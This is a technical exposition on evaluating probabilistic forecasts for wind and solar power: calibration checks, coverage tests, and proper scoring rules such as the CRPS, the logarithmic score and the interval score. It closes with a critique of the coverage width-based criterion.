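Forecast probabilities such as 31.2% and 31.7% seldom repeat exactly, so forecasters traditionally group them into bins, often ten of equal width. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted 86 daily forecasts of rain at Niamey, Niger, and showed that changing from ten bins to nine or eleven drastically altered the reliability diagram.

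Their alternative, called CORP, lets the data determine the bins. It assumes only that the event should not become less frequent as its forecast probability rises. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sort the forecasts by probability, and write 1 beside each if the event happened and 0 if it did not.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, replace both with their average.
3. Repeat, averaging over whole groups where necessary, until the values never fall.

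Suppose the forecast probabilities are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second outcome is higher than the third, so the method averages them and gets 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. At Niamey, it put all the ECMWF ensemble's forecasts between 17% and 38% in one group and those between 40% and 81% in another. Rain fell after 12.5% of the forecasts in the first group and 48% of those in the second, so the ensemble's probabilities of rain were mostly too high.

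Dimitriadis and colleagues also add a band around the diagonal. They repeatedly simulate outcomes as if the forecast probabilities were correct and draw the band so that it contains 90% of the resulting curves at each point. A curve that stays inside the band may differ from the diagonal only by chance. The method assumes that the forecast cases are independent or at least exchangeable, so the band is probably too narrow for hourly wind power. Messner and colleagues recommend accounting for the correlation between hours in such bands.

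*Model Diagnostics and Forecast Evaluation for Quantiles* (Gneiting, Wolffram and colleagues, 2023) applies the same ideas to quantiles. A forecast of the 0.95 quantile is unconditionally calibrated if output is below it in 95% of all hours. It is conditionally calibrated if this also holds among the hours with the same forecast value. Suppose the forecast is 40 MW in half of all hours and 80 MW in the rest, and output is below it in 90% of the 40 MW hours and all of the 80 MW hours. This averages to 95%, so the forecast is unconditionally calibrated, but it is not conditionally calibrated because 40 MW is too low and 80 MW is too high. A quantile reliability diagram shows such errors by plotting an estimate of the true quantile against the forecast quantile.

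Distance from the diagonal can mislead where the diagram contains few forecasts. In the solar study by Gneiting and colleagues, the clear-sky reference's low quantile was far from the diagonal between about 300 and 700 watts per square metre at one station, but this barely affected its score because it seldom forecast values in that range. The neural network with truncated normal curves was off the diagonal where it made many of its forecasts, which worsened its score far more.

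### The Stateline study

Gneiting and colleagues tested their approach on wind-speed forecasts for the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border between Oregon and Washington. They compared three methods of forecasting hourly average wind speed two hours ahead. The test ran from May to November 2003 and included 5,136 forecasts from each method.

The persistence method took the latest wind speed and added its own 19 most recent errors to form a distribution. The autoregressive method modelled the daily cycle and the recent measurements at the site, and issued a normal distribution censored at zero. The regime-switching method also used measurements from two weather towers elsewhere in the region. It identified the current weather regime and used a separate model for each regime. The autoregressive method re-estimated its model from the latest 40 days of data, and the regime-switching method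 re-estimated its models from the latest 45.

| Method | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Width of 50% interval (m/s) | Width of 90% interval (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 2.63 | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 2.74 | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 88.4% | 2.20 | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The regime-switching method was the sharpest, with 90% intervals 19% narrower than the autoregressive method's. It also had the lowest CRPS in all seven months. If the two methods had been equally good, the regime-switching method would have had a 1 in 128 chance of scoring better than the autoregressive method in every month.

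The autoregressive method's 90% intervals came closest to 90% coverage, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6% of outcomes and its PIT histogram was humped. The other two methods' histograms looked flat. A forecaster who checked only the 90% intervals would have judged the autoregressive method the best calibrated of the three.

Gneiting and colleagues also looked at the PIT values in time order. With ideal forecasts two hours ahead, PIT values can be correlated between neighbouring hours but not between hours further apart. The regime-switching method seemed to meet this condition. With the autoregressive method, unusually large errors tended to cluster for up to five hours, as did unusually small ones, which suggests that its intervals did not widen and narrow quickly enough as the weather changed.

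The marginal check also showed that the forecasts wrongly gave some probability to a wind speed of exactly zero, when the hourly average was almost never below 1 m/s. Replacing the censored normal distribution with a truncated one improved the regime-switching method slightly but consistently. That method's PIT histogram had looked flat, so the PIT alone would not have shown a need for the change.

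### Testing whether misses are random

Whether 88.4% is close enough to 90% is partly a statistical question. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most researchers tested only overall coverage, even when the size of the errors clearly changed over time. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011), in *Testing interval forecasts*, set out Christoffersen's three hypotheses. The first is that misses happen with the stated probability α, and the second is that they are independent of one another. The third combines the two, so that the chance of a miss is always α, regardless of earlier misses.

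A likelihood-ratio test of the first hypothesis compares how probable the record is under the stated miss rate and under the observed one. With m misses in n hours, the statistic is

LR = 2 × [m × ln((m / n) / α) + (n − m) × ln((1 − m / n) / (1 − α))]

If the intervals are correct and the misses are independent, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For 130 misses in 1,000 hours with α = 0.1, the statistic is 9.2, so the intervals are almost certainly too narrow.

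To test independence, Christoffersen compares the chance of a miss after a miss with the chance after a success. Suppose there are exactly 100 misses in 1,000 hours, but 40 of them directly follow another miss. The coverage statistic is zero, a perfect result, but the chance of a miss is 40% after a miss and about 7% after a success. The independence statistic is about 75, far above the same threshold of 3.84.

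This test can be unfair to day-ahead forecasts. A forecaster who issues all 24 hours at once can't learn from a miss at 9 am before forecasting 10 am, so even ideal forecasts will have runs of misses. A fair test compares hours far enough apart that the forecaster knew the earlier outcome when issuing the later forecast.

The daily cycle causes a different problem, especially for solar power. If intervals are too narrow around noon and too wide in the morning, the misses follow a 24-hour pattern that is poorly captured by comparing neighbouring hours. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found Christoffersen's approach inappropriate when the size of errors changes on a regular cycle, and proposed a regression-based test instead.

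Dumitrescu and colleagues divide the record into blocks and count the misses in each. If the intervals are correct and the misses independent, the counts follow a binomial distribution. In blocks of 24 hours with α = 0.1, the counts should have a mean of 2.4 and a variance of about 2.2. If most blocks have no misses and a few have ten, the variance is much too high. The method can detect dependence between any hours in a block, not only neighbouring ones. In simulations with a miss rate of 1%, it rejected correct intervals about as often as intended, whereas Christoffersen's combined test rejected them too rarely in small samples.

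### When the sharper forecast is less well calibrated

In the Stateline results, only the best method, regime-switching, fails the coverage test. Its statistic is 14.0, compared with 3.6 for persistence and 0.9 for the autoregressive method. Correlation between neighbouring hours would weaken this result but probably not reverse it. A user who followed the rule strictly would have to discard the regime-switching method and choose between two much less informative ones.

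The test result also depends on the amount of data. With the same 88.4% coverage over only 500 hours, the statistic would be 1.4 and the regime-switching method would pass. Messner and colleagues advise treating reliability as something a forecast either has or lacks, and not ranking forecasts by it. This works well for large faults, but with a long enough record, almost any real forecast will fail because of small ones.

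A better approach is to correct calibration first and then compare sharpness. If the errors at Stateline were roughly normal, the regime-switching intervals would have needed to be about 5% wider to contain 90% of outcomes. Their average width would then have been about 5.6 m/s, still 15% less than the autoregressive method's.

Recalibration can reverse a ranking, as it did for the rain forecasts for Niamey. Dimitriadis and colleagues scored them by the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The raw ECMWF ensemble scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the overall frequency of rain. A version corrected by EMOS scored 0.232. After CORP recalibration, the raw ensemble would have scored 0.200 and the EMOS version 0.214. The raw ensemble was better at telling wet days from dry ones, but poor calibration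 had worsened its original score. The recalibration used the same 86 days as the scores, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new days.

Sometimes a user can't recalibrate, for example because a supplier provides no past forecasts. How much miscalibration is acceptable then depends on the decision. Suppose a trader wants the 0.25 quantile for hour B but receives the 0.28 quantile, and so bids 22.4 MW instead of 20 MW. At the earlier costs of €10 per MWh of surplus and €30 per MWh of shortage, this raises the expected cost from €300 to just over €301. A much sharper forecast would easily make up for that. But if a grid operator sizes its reserve with a 0.99 quantile that is really the 0.98 quantile, it will run short twice as often as planned. Baviera and Manzoni (2024), in *Tailoring the Tails*, warn that forecasters of electricity demand often gain sharpness by sacrificing reliability,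 which they consider crucial in the tails.

*On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (2018) argues for replacing intervals with full distributions, because known proper scoring rules can rank distributions directly. This argument is weaker for central intervals, because their ends are specific quantiles and the pinball loss can score each one.

The rule has a more serious weakness when calibration is checked only on average. Suppose hours A and B are equally common, and a forecaster issues the full range of 30 to 50 MW for hour A but only 8 to 72 MW for hour B. Coverage is 100% in the A hours and 80% in the B hours, which averages 90%. The average width is 42 MW, compared with 45 MW for the correct 90% intervals. The forecaster looks sharper than the ideal one because its intervals miss more often in the B hours, when output is most uncertain. Gneiting and colleagues prove that a forecaster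 who issues whole distributions can likewise have a perfectly flat PIT histogram and a lower average variance than the ideal forecaster.

To catch this, a user can check coverage and PIT histograms separately by season, lead time and forecast (not actual) wind speed. The published scores for Stateline are monthly, but the coverage figures combine all seven months, so the intervals could have been too narrow in at least one month.

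Small groups also produce false alarms. With 20 groups of 200 independent hours each, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would on average have about one group with coverage outside 86% to 94%. Low coverage in one group is therefore weak evidence of a fault unless it recurs in the next year's data.

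## Proper scoring rules for whole distributions

Checking calibration and sharpness separately can fail to show which forecast is better, as it did at Stateline. A scoring rule combines the two in a single score S(F, y), computed from the forecast distribution F and the actual output y. Lower scores indicate better forecasts. To compare forecasters, the user averages each one's scores over the same hours.

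The comparison is only fair if honest forecasts get the best scores. Suppose a forecaster believes that output has the distribution G. A scoring rule is proper if the forecaster cannot expect a better score by reporting some other distribution F:

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)], where Y has distribution G

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G. The squared error of the forecast's mean is proper but not strictly proper. The distributions for hours A and B both have a mean of 40 MW, so this rule gives them the same score. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced a proper score in 1950 to stop forecasters from gaming their evaluations. John McCarthy gave the general condition in 1956, according to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

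### How a forecaster can gain by misreporting

Suppose a user asks for the probability that output in hour B will be below 20 MW, and the true probability is 25%. The user records 1 if this happens and 0 if it doesn't, and scores the forecast by its absolute difference from that record, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who reports 25% has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. Reporting 0% lowers the expected score to 0.25, so a forecaster who knows the true probability does better by reporting no risk at all.

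The linear score, −f(y), has a similar fault. It depends only on the forecast density f at the output y that occurred, and a higher density gives a better score. On the calm night described earlier, the density falls in a straight line from its peak at 0 MW to zero at 40 MW. Reporting this distribution honestly gives an expected score of −0.033. A forecaster who claims that output is certain to be below 1 MW has a better expected score, −0.049, even though the claim is wrong 95% of the time.

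Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, found the same effect in 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, issued 48 hours ahead. They centered a normal curve on the mean of a five-member ensemble and set its standard deviation to r times the ensemble's. The ensemble's members differed too little, so r needed to be well above 1. Four proper scores were best at values of r from 1.62 to 2.41, but the linear score was best at r = 0.05, which implies almost no uncertainty.

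An improper score can also rank the wrong forecaster first when nobody is trying to game it. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) describes a simulation with five forecasters. Three of them shared the most complete information, but only one used it correctly, while the other two misstated the distribution. The linear score ranked one of those two first, whereas two strictly proper scores ranked the correct forecaster first.

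### The Brier score

The Brier score applies to a single event, such as output at or below some level z. The forecast probability is F(z). Write 1{Y ≤ z} for a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

(F(z) − 1{Y ≤ z})²

The event happens with its true probability, G(z), so the expected score is

G(z) × (F(z) − 1)² + (1 − G(z)) × F(z)²

Multiplying this out and rearranging gives

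E(F(z) − 1{Y ≤ z})² = (F(z) − G(z))² + G(z)(1 − G(z))

The forecaster cannot change the last term. The first term is zero if F(z) = G(z) and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper for the probability of this event. For output below 20 MW in hour B, an honest forecast of 25% has an expected score of 0.1875. Reporting either 10% or 40% raises it to 0.21.

### Adding up the Brier scores at every level

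The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier scores for every possible level of output:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Integrating the previous result over z gives its expected value:

E[CRPS(F, Y)] = ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz + ∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz

Again, only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero only if F and G are the same distribution. The CRPS is therefore strictly proper, provided that the distributions have finite means, which is always true of power output. For a point forecast, F jumps from 0 to 1 at the forecast value and the CRPS equals the absolute error, so a user can compare point forecasts and distributions on one scale.

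The CRPS can also be written with expected absolute differences. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The first term measures how far the forecast was from the outcome, and the second lowers the score to allow for the uncertainty the forecaster stated. If output in hour B is 50 MW, the first term is 21.25 MW and the second is 13.33 MW, so the CRPS is 7.92 MW.

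The third form uses the pinball loss of the forecast's quantile Q(τ) at every level:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 × ∫ pinball loss of Q(τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

Some papers leave out the factor 2, including *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) and the one by Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen. Without it, a point forecast that is wrong by 10 MW would score 5 MW, while the other two forms correctly give 10 MW. Published values are therefore comparable only if the researchers calculated the same version. Doubling the average pinball loss also only approximates the CRPS if the average covers just a few levels. With the nine levels of the 2024 competition, it would overstate the expected CRPS of a correct uniform distribution, such as the one for hour A or B, by 10%.

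### Three forecasts and two outcomes

The table gives the CRPS, in MW, of three forecasts for the same hour: the distribution for hour A (30 to 50 MW), the distribution for hour B (0 to 80 MW), and a point forecast of 40 MW.

| Forecast | Output is 50 MW | Output is 70 MW |
|---|---|---|
| A's distribution | **6.67** | 26.67 |
| B's distribution | 7.92 | **17.92** |
| Point forecast of 40 MW | 10.00 | 30.00 |

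If output is 50 MW, the narrow distribution scores best because output is at the edge of its range. If output is 70 MW, the wide distribution scores best because it allowed for such a high output. One outcome can't settle which forecast is better, since the point forecast would have scored a perfect zero if output had been exactly 40 MW.

Averages over many hours are more informative. These are the expected scores, in MW, when each forecast is issued for every hour of one kind:

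| Forecast | In A hours | In B hours |
|---|---|---|
| A's distribution | **3.33** | 17.08 |
| B's distribution | 7.08 | **13.33** |
| Point forecast of 40 MW | 5.00 | 20.00 |

The correct distribution scores best in both cases, as it must with a proper score. In the A hours, though, the point forecast beats B's distribution, so a distribution that greatly exaggerates the uncertainty can score worse than a single number.

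### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is −log f(y), where f is again the forecast density. The proof that it is proper uses the fact that log t is never greater than t − 1. If the true density is g, misreporting it as f changes the expected score by

E[−log f(Y)] − E[−log g(Y)] = −E[log(f(Y) / g(Y))] ≥ 1 − E[f(Y) / g(Y)] ≥ 0

The last step holds because the expected ratio is the integral of f over the outputs that can occur, which is at most 1. Equality requires f and g to be the same. The linear score also uses only f(y), and taking the logarithm makes it proper. The maximum likelihood method described earlier minimises the average logarithmic score.

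When the logarithm has base 2, a difference of one bit in this score means that one forecaster gave the outcome twice the density that the other did. If output is 45 MW, A's distribution has a density of 1/20 per MW there and B's has 1/80, so A's is better by two bits. If output is 70 MW, A's distribution gives it no density, so A's score is infinite and no later success can make up for it.

### Choosing between the CRPS and the logarithmic score

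The two scores differ greatly in how they penalise a forecast when an unlikely outcome occurs. Suppose two forecasters issue normal distributions centred on 40 MW, one with a standard deviation of 5 MW and the other 10 MW. The logarithmic scores below use natural logarithms.

| Output | CRPS, 5 MW | CRPS, 10 MW | Log score, 5 MW | Log score, 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 MW | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
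| 80 MW | 37.2 | 34.4 | 34.5 | 11.2 |

The confident forecaster gains a little whenever output is 40 MW and loses when it is 80 MW. Three hours at 40 MW are enough to make up for one hour at 80 MW under the CRPS, but it takes 34 hours under the logarithmic score.

Whether such a harsh penalty is useful depends on what caused the surprise. If a front arrived early, the confident forecaster seriously understated the risk, and a grid operator would want the score to reflect that. But if the farm had an outage that nobody recorded, one faulty entry could decide the ranking. In the air-pressure forecasts, the ensemble members sometimes agreed almost perfectly and were still wrong. Gneiting and Raftery report that these few cases pushed the best r for the logarithmic score up to 2.41, and consider the CRPS an attractive alternative because it is less sensitive to them.

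Zero output is a more practical problem, because the logarithmic score needs a density and a point mass has none. The user can score the hours at zero by −log of the probability given to zero and all other hours by the density, but only if every forecaster gives zero its own probability. Otherwise, a forecaster could spread a 9% chance of zero output over a range only 0.001 MW wide, which has a density of 90 per MW, and get an extremely good score in every hour with no output. Gneiting and Raftery report a similar case from a 2005 forecasting challenge, in which the logarithmic score encouraged entrants to place artificially high densities on particular values. The CRPS avoids the problem because it uses F, which exists with or without point masses.

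Ensembles have no density either. To use the logarithmic score, the forecaster must first smooth the members or fit a curve to them, and the result then depends partly on that choice. The CRPS needs only the K members x₁ to x_K:

CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2K²)

With members at 20, 40 and 60 MW and an output of 50 MW, the formula gives 16.67 − 8.89 = 7.78 MW. The second term includes each member's distance from itself, which is always zero, so it understates the spread of the distribution that the members came from. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe a correction for small ensembles that replaces 2K² with 2K(K − 1), which here lowers the score to 3.33 MW. The correction changes the score much less with 50 members.

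The main argument for the logarithmic score is that it depends only on the density at the output that occurred. Under mild conditions, it is the only proper score for continuous quantities with this property. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, objects that the CRPS can favour a forecast that ruled out what happened. Suppose one forecaster gives equal chances to output of 5 to 15 MW and 45 to 55 MW, and another gives equal chances to 25 to 35 MW and 65 to 75 MW. If output is 30 MW, the first forecaster gets the better (lower) CRPS, 9.2 MW against 10.4 MW, even though the first gave 30 MW no chance and the second gave a 50% chance to the range around it.

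In electricity trading, such results have a fairly direct meaning, although Du argues that they are hard to interpret and misleading for decisions. As shown earlier, a producer that faces fixed unit costs for surplus and shortage pays in proportion to the pinball loss of the quantile it bids. The CRPS is therefore proportional to the average cost of producers who bid quantiles at every level, provided the two unit costs have the same sum for every producer. In the example, the first forecaster's clients would have paid less on average, because the second forecaster's range of 65 to 75 MW led many clients to bid far too high. A trader's costs depend on distance from the outcome, even if that distance is a poor guide to which forecaster understood the weather better.

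Converting forecasts from one quantity to another, such as from wind speed to power, can also reverse a CRPS ranking. Du compares two forecasts of wind speed and then cubes the speeds to represent power. For outcomes between 11.5 and 11.9 on the speed scale, one forecast has the better CRPS before cubing and the other has the better CRPS afterwards. Differences in the logarithmic score between forecasts stay the same under any smooth, one-to-one transformation. But a real power curve is flat at both ends, so many wind speeds give the same output and that result does not fully apply. Scoring power forecasts on power is therefore safer, whichever score is used.

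The logarithmic score can need less data than the CRPS to rank forecasters correctly. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated outcomes from a normal distribution and compared four forecasters, each of whom estimated a different type of distribution from past data. With a million outcomes, both scores correctly ranked the normal forecaster first. With only 1,000, the logarithmic score still did, but the CRPS favoured a log-normal forecaster. When the outcomes came from a skewed distribution instead, the CRPS with 1,000 outcomes ranked two estimated distributions ahead of the true one. Simulated outcomes contain no unrecorded outages or hours stuck at zero, so the logarithmic score's advantage would probably be smaller for a wind farm. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend using several scores together, which seems sensible whenever the forecasts have densities.

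### Splitting a score into three parts

A single average doesn't show why a forecaster did well or badly. Researchers therefore split it into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Arnold and colleagues explain how to calculate each part from three average scores: one for the original forecasts, one for the same forecasts after recalibration, and one for a forecast that always gives the overall distribution of outcomes. The third score is the uncertainty term, which measures how hard the outcomes are to predict. Miscalibration is how much recalibration improves the original score. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the overall distribution, so it measures how well the forecaster tells one situation from another.

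The table shows this for the CRPS, in MW, when hours A and B are equally common. One forecaster swaps the two distributions, as in the earlier example of marginal calibration.

| Forecaster | CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distribution for each hour | 8.33 | 0 | 0.94 | 9.27 |
| Overall distribution for every hour | 9.27 | 0 | 0 | 9.27 |
| The two distributions swapped | 12.08 | 3.75 | 0.94 | 9.27 |
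| Point forecast of 40 MW for every hour | 12.50 | 3.23 | 0 | 9.27 |

The last two forecasters have similar scores but different faults. The one who swaps the distributions can tell the two kinds of hour apart perfectly, so recalibration would give that forecaster the best possible score. Recalibrating the constant point forecast would only produce the overall distribution. The uncertainty term is the same for everyone who forecasts these hours but would differ at another farm, so a lower CRPS there might only mean that the weather is easier to forecast.

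In the rain forecasts for Niamey, the raw ECMWF ensemble also had higher discrimination than the version corrected by EMOS (0.044 against 0.030), but it scored worse because its miscalibration was much higher (0.066 against 0.018).

Splitting the CRPS is harder because forecast distributions rarely repeat. If every forecast is different, a naive recalibration replaces each one with the single outcome that followed it. The recalibrated score is then zero, so the whole original score counts as miscalibration. One can instead split the Brier score at each output level, or the pinball loss at each quantile level, and add up the parts, but this checks each level separately, not the distribution as a whole. Arnold and colleagues extend the CORP method from single events to distributions by assuming that outcomes tend to be higher when the forecast distribution is higher. Their version never produces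 a negative part, whereas an older, widely used method can.

### A biased forecast in second place

A forecast can score well under a proper scoring rule and still be poorly calibrated, because strong discrimination can make up for a bias. UI BUD came second in the forecasting track of the 2024 competition, but Browell and colleagues found that its forecasts were substantially biased. Forecasts from most of the other top five teams were well calibrated. UI BUD was one of several teams whose forecasts were consistently too high, especially at night, perhaps because the training data contained no period like the cable fault at Hornsea 1.

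A bias can be obvious in a calibration check and still raise the CRPS only slightly. Suppose a forecaster issues a range of 8 to 88 MW for every hour B, which is 8 MW too high. Output then falls below the 0.1 quantile in 20% of hours, twice as often as it should. But the expected CRPS rises by only 6%, from 13.33 to 14.11 MW, because the penalty depends on the squared difference between F and G, which is small when the two are close. UI BUD's lead over the third-placed team was also about 6%, so an unbiased rival with slightly less information about the weather could easily have finished behind UI BUD.

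Browell and colleagues add that forecasters who only want to minimise the pinball loss may trade calibration against sharpness. A proper score still doesn't reward bias, because whatever information a forecaster has, the correctly calibrated distribution given that information always has the best expected score. The trade-off arises when choosing between imperfect models, where the sharper one may win despite being biased. UI BUD needed to reduce its loss by just over 4% to overtake the winner, so correcting its bias might have been enough.

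The ranking doesn't show that an operator who used UI BUD's 0.1 quantile without adjustment would have run short more often than planned. The score also doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, so users still need the calibration checks.

### Why proper scores can disagree

Given enough data, all strictly proper scores rank the true distribution first. They also agree on which of two forecasters is better if both are perfectly calibrated and one has all the other's information and more. Real forecasters seldom meet either condition, so their ranking can depend on the choice of score even with unlimited data.

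Du gives an example with two wrong forecasts, one too wide and one too narrow by the same factor. In the version below, output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 MW, and all the forecasts have the correct mean.

| Forecast standard deviation | Expected CRPS (MW) | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW (correct) | **5.64** | **3.72** |
| 20 MW | 6.56 | 4.04 |
| 5 MW | 6.10 | 4.53 |

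The CRPS ranks the narrow forecast second and the logarithmic score ranks the wide one second, but neither ranking is a mistake. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out that there is no clear criterion for preferring one proper score to another, and *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) treats the choice as a question of which kind of imperfect forecast is preferable. For wind and solar power, the decisions people make with the forecasts can help answer that question.

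Consider a user who can pay c to avoid a loss of 1 if some event happens. It is worth paying whenever the probability of the event is above c. A forecast that is too high can make the user pay c for nothing. One that is too low can leave the user with the full loss, which is 1 − c more than protection would have cost. Every proper score for a single event is, apart from technical details, a weighted sum of these avoidable costs over users with different values of c, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for a software library, explains:

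Brier score: weight 2 for every c

Logarithmic score: weight 1 / (c × (1 − c))

The Brier score weights all users equally, while the logarithmic score gives a user with c = 0.01 about 25 times the weight of one with c = 0.5. The grid operator described earlier, who pays €5 for reserve to avoid a €500 shortage, has a c of 0.01. That operator benefits from the logarithmic score's severe penalty when an event occurs that the forecaster thought almost impossible. A trader whose surplus and shortage cost similar amounts has little reason to want that penalty.

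The CRPS adds up Brier scores, so it gives equal weight to every c and to every MW of output. Very uncertain hours therefore dominate the average. If a forecaster makes the ranges for hours A and B twice as wide as they should be, the expected CRPS rises four times as much in hour B as in hour A, because B's range is four times as wide as A's. The logarithmic score rises by 0.69 in both. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a rescaled version of the CRPS that corrects this imbalance. A producer who pays for each MWh of error probably shouldn't use it, because uncertain hours do cost the producer more.

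Equal weights also mean that errors in the extremes barely affect the CRPS. When the forecast for hour B is correct, quantile levels above 0.99 contribute only 0.03% of the expected score, so a forecaster could get the 99% reserve requirement badly wrong and score almost as well. An operator can score that quantile directly with the pinball loss, or use a version of the CRPS with more weight on extreme outputs. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, even with this extra weight, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can come arbitrarily close to the best possible expected score, whatever the true distribution.

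## Scoring intervals, and criteria that can be gamed

Many forecasters publish only an interval, which is not enough to calculate the CRPS or the logarithmic score. The interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, needs only the ends of the interval and the outcome. For an interval from l to u with a nominal coverage of 1 − α, and an output of y, it is

interval score = (u − l) + (2 / α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

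The distance is zero if output falls inside the interval. For a 90% interval, 2 / α is 20, so output that falls 1 MW outside the interval raises the score as much as 20 MW of extra width.

The 90% interval runs from 31 to 49 MW for hour A and from 4 to 76 MW for hour B. If output is 50 MW, A's interval misses by 1 MW and scores 18 + 20 × 1 = 38, while B's scores its width, 72. If output is 70 MW, A's interval misses by 21 MW and scores 438, while B's still scores 72.

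### Two pinball losses in one score

The ends of a central interval are the quantiles at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2, so the pinball loss can score each of them. If output is inside the interval, the two losses add up to

(α/2) × (y − l) + (α/2) × (u − y) = (α/2) × (u − l)

If output is above the interval by a distance d, they add up to

(α/2) × (u − l + d) + (1 − α/2) × d = (α/2) × (u − l) + d

Multiplying either sum by 2 / α gives the interval score, and the same holds when output falls below the interval. Each pinball loss has its lowest expected value at its own quantile. The interval score is therefore proper, in the sense that a forecaster asked for a central interval gets the best expected score by reporting the one they believe.

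Other scores for central intervals have this property too. A producer who worries more about shortage could put more weight on the pinball loss at the lower end, and honest reporting would still be best. But Brehmer and Gneiting prove that the interval score is essentially the only such score that treats both ends alike and stays the same when the interval and the outcome shift by the same amount.

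They also point out that the interval score remains valid when a correct interval contains more than its nominal share of outcomes, as happens at a farm with many hours of zero output. In their example, the outcome is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with chances of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The ranges from 1 to 2 and from 0 to 3 are both correct central 80% intervals. The first contains 80% of outcomes and the second contains all of them, but both have an expected score of 3.

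Published interval scores are not always on the same scale. *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training* (Kabir, Khosravi and colleagues, 2019) describes a version from wind power research that equals the interval score multiplied by −2α. In that version, the score of 38 above would be −7.6, and values closer to zero are better.

### Coverage and width as separate numbers

Energy papers often report empirical coverage as the prediction interval coverage probability (PICP). They also give the average width, which is sometimes divided by the range of the observed outputs and called PINAW. *CoCopula* (2026), a study of renewable forecasts for three American grids, reports coverage, average width and the interval score, as do Moradi and colleagues.

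Coverage and width help explain a method's score. The method by Gangwar and colleagues scored better than competing methods in forecasts one hour ahead. For sunlight this was due to better coverage, and for wind speed it was mainly due to narrower intervals.

Ranking forecasters by these two numbers is harder. If one forecaster has 92% coverage and the other has narrower intervals with 89%, somebody has to decide how much width a percentage point of coverage is worth. Even when coverage is equal, the narrower intervals can be worse, as with the forecaster described earlier who issued 30 to 50 MW in hour A and 8 to 72 MW in hour B.

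### The coverage width-based criterion

Abbas Khosravi and colleagues merged the two numbers into the coverage width-based criterion, or CWC, around 2010. They used it to train neural networks that output the two ends of an interval directly, and then to compare the results. Lower values are supposed to be better:

CWC = average width, if coverage is at least nominal

CWC = average width × (1 + exp(η × (nominal coverage − empirical coverage))), otherwise

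The constant η sets how heavily the criterion penalizes low coverage, and Kabir and colleagues give its value as 50. The table shows how four forecasters score on the criterion when hours A and B are equally common. All values except coverage are in MW.

| 90% intervals issued | Coverage | Average width | CWC | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 31 to 49 in A, 4 to 76 in B | 90% | 45 | 45 | **47.5** |
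| 30 to 50 in A, 8 to 72 in B | 90% | 42 | 42 | 50 |
| 8 to 72 in both | 90% | 64 | 64 | 72 |
| The single value 40 in both | 0% | 0 | **0** | 250 |

A point forecast gets the best possible CWC, because its width is zero and zero times any penalty is zero. The CWC also gives a better score to the forecaster who takes too much risk in the B hours than to the one with the correct intervals. The interval score ranks the correct intervals first because it accounts for how far each outcome falls outside its interval, and the misses in the B hours are large.

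The penalty also starts abruptly. If 900 of 1,000 outcomes fall inside their 90% intervals, there is no penalty, but if 899 do, the CWC is slightly more than twice the average width. At Stateline, the regime-switching method had the best CRPS but slightly low coverage. With η = 50, its CWC would have been 17.1, compared with 6.55 for the autoregressive method and 18.7 for persistence.

### The counterexample by Pinson and Tastu

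Khosravi and colleagues used the CWC in two wind power papers to decide which forecasting methods were better. Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, objected that the criterion is not proper, so nobody could be sure of those comparisons. They proved it with a quantity x that lies between 0 and 1 and has the density

g(x) = 12 × (x − ½)²

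Values near 0 and 1 are the most likely, roughly as at a farm that is usually either idle or at full output. The cumulative distribution function is

G(x) = 4 × (x − ½)³ + ½

Setting G(x) to 0.05 and 0.95 gives the correct central 90% interval, from 0.017 to 0.983. Its coverage is exactly 90%, so its CWC equals its width, 0.966.

Suppose another forecaster issues the whole range from 0 to 1 for a randomly chosen 90% of forecasts and the single value 0.5 for the rest. Coverage is again 90%, because the whole range always contains the outcome and the single value almost never does. The average width is 0.9, and so is the CWC. The criterion therefore ranks intervals that contain no information above the correct ones.

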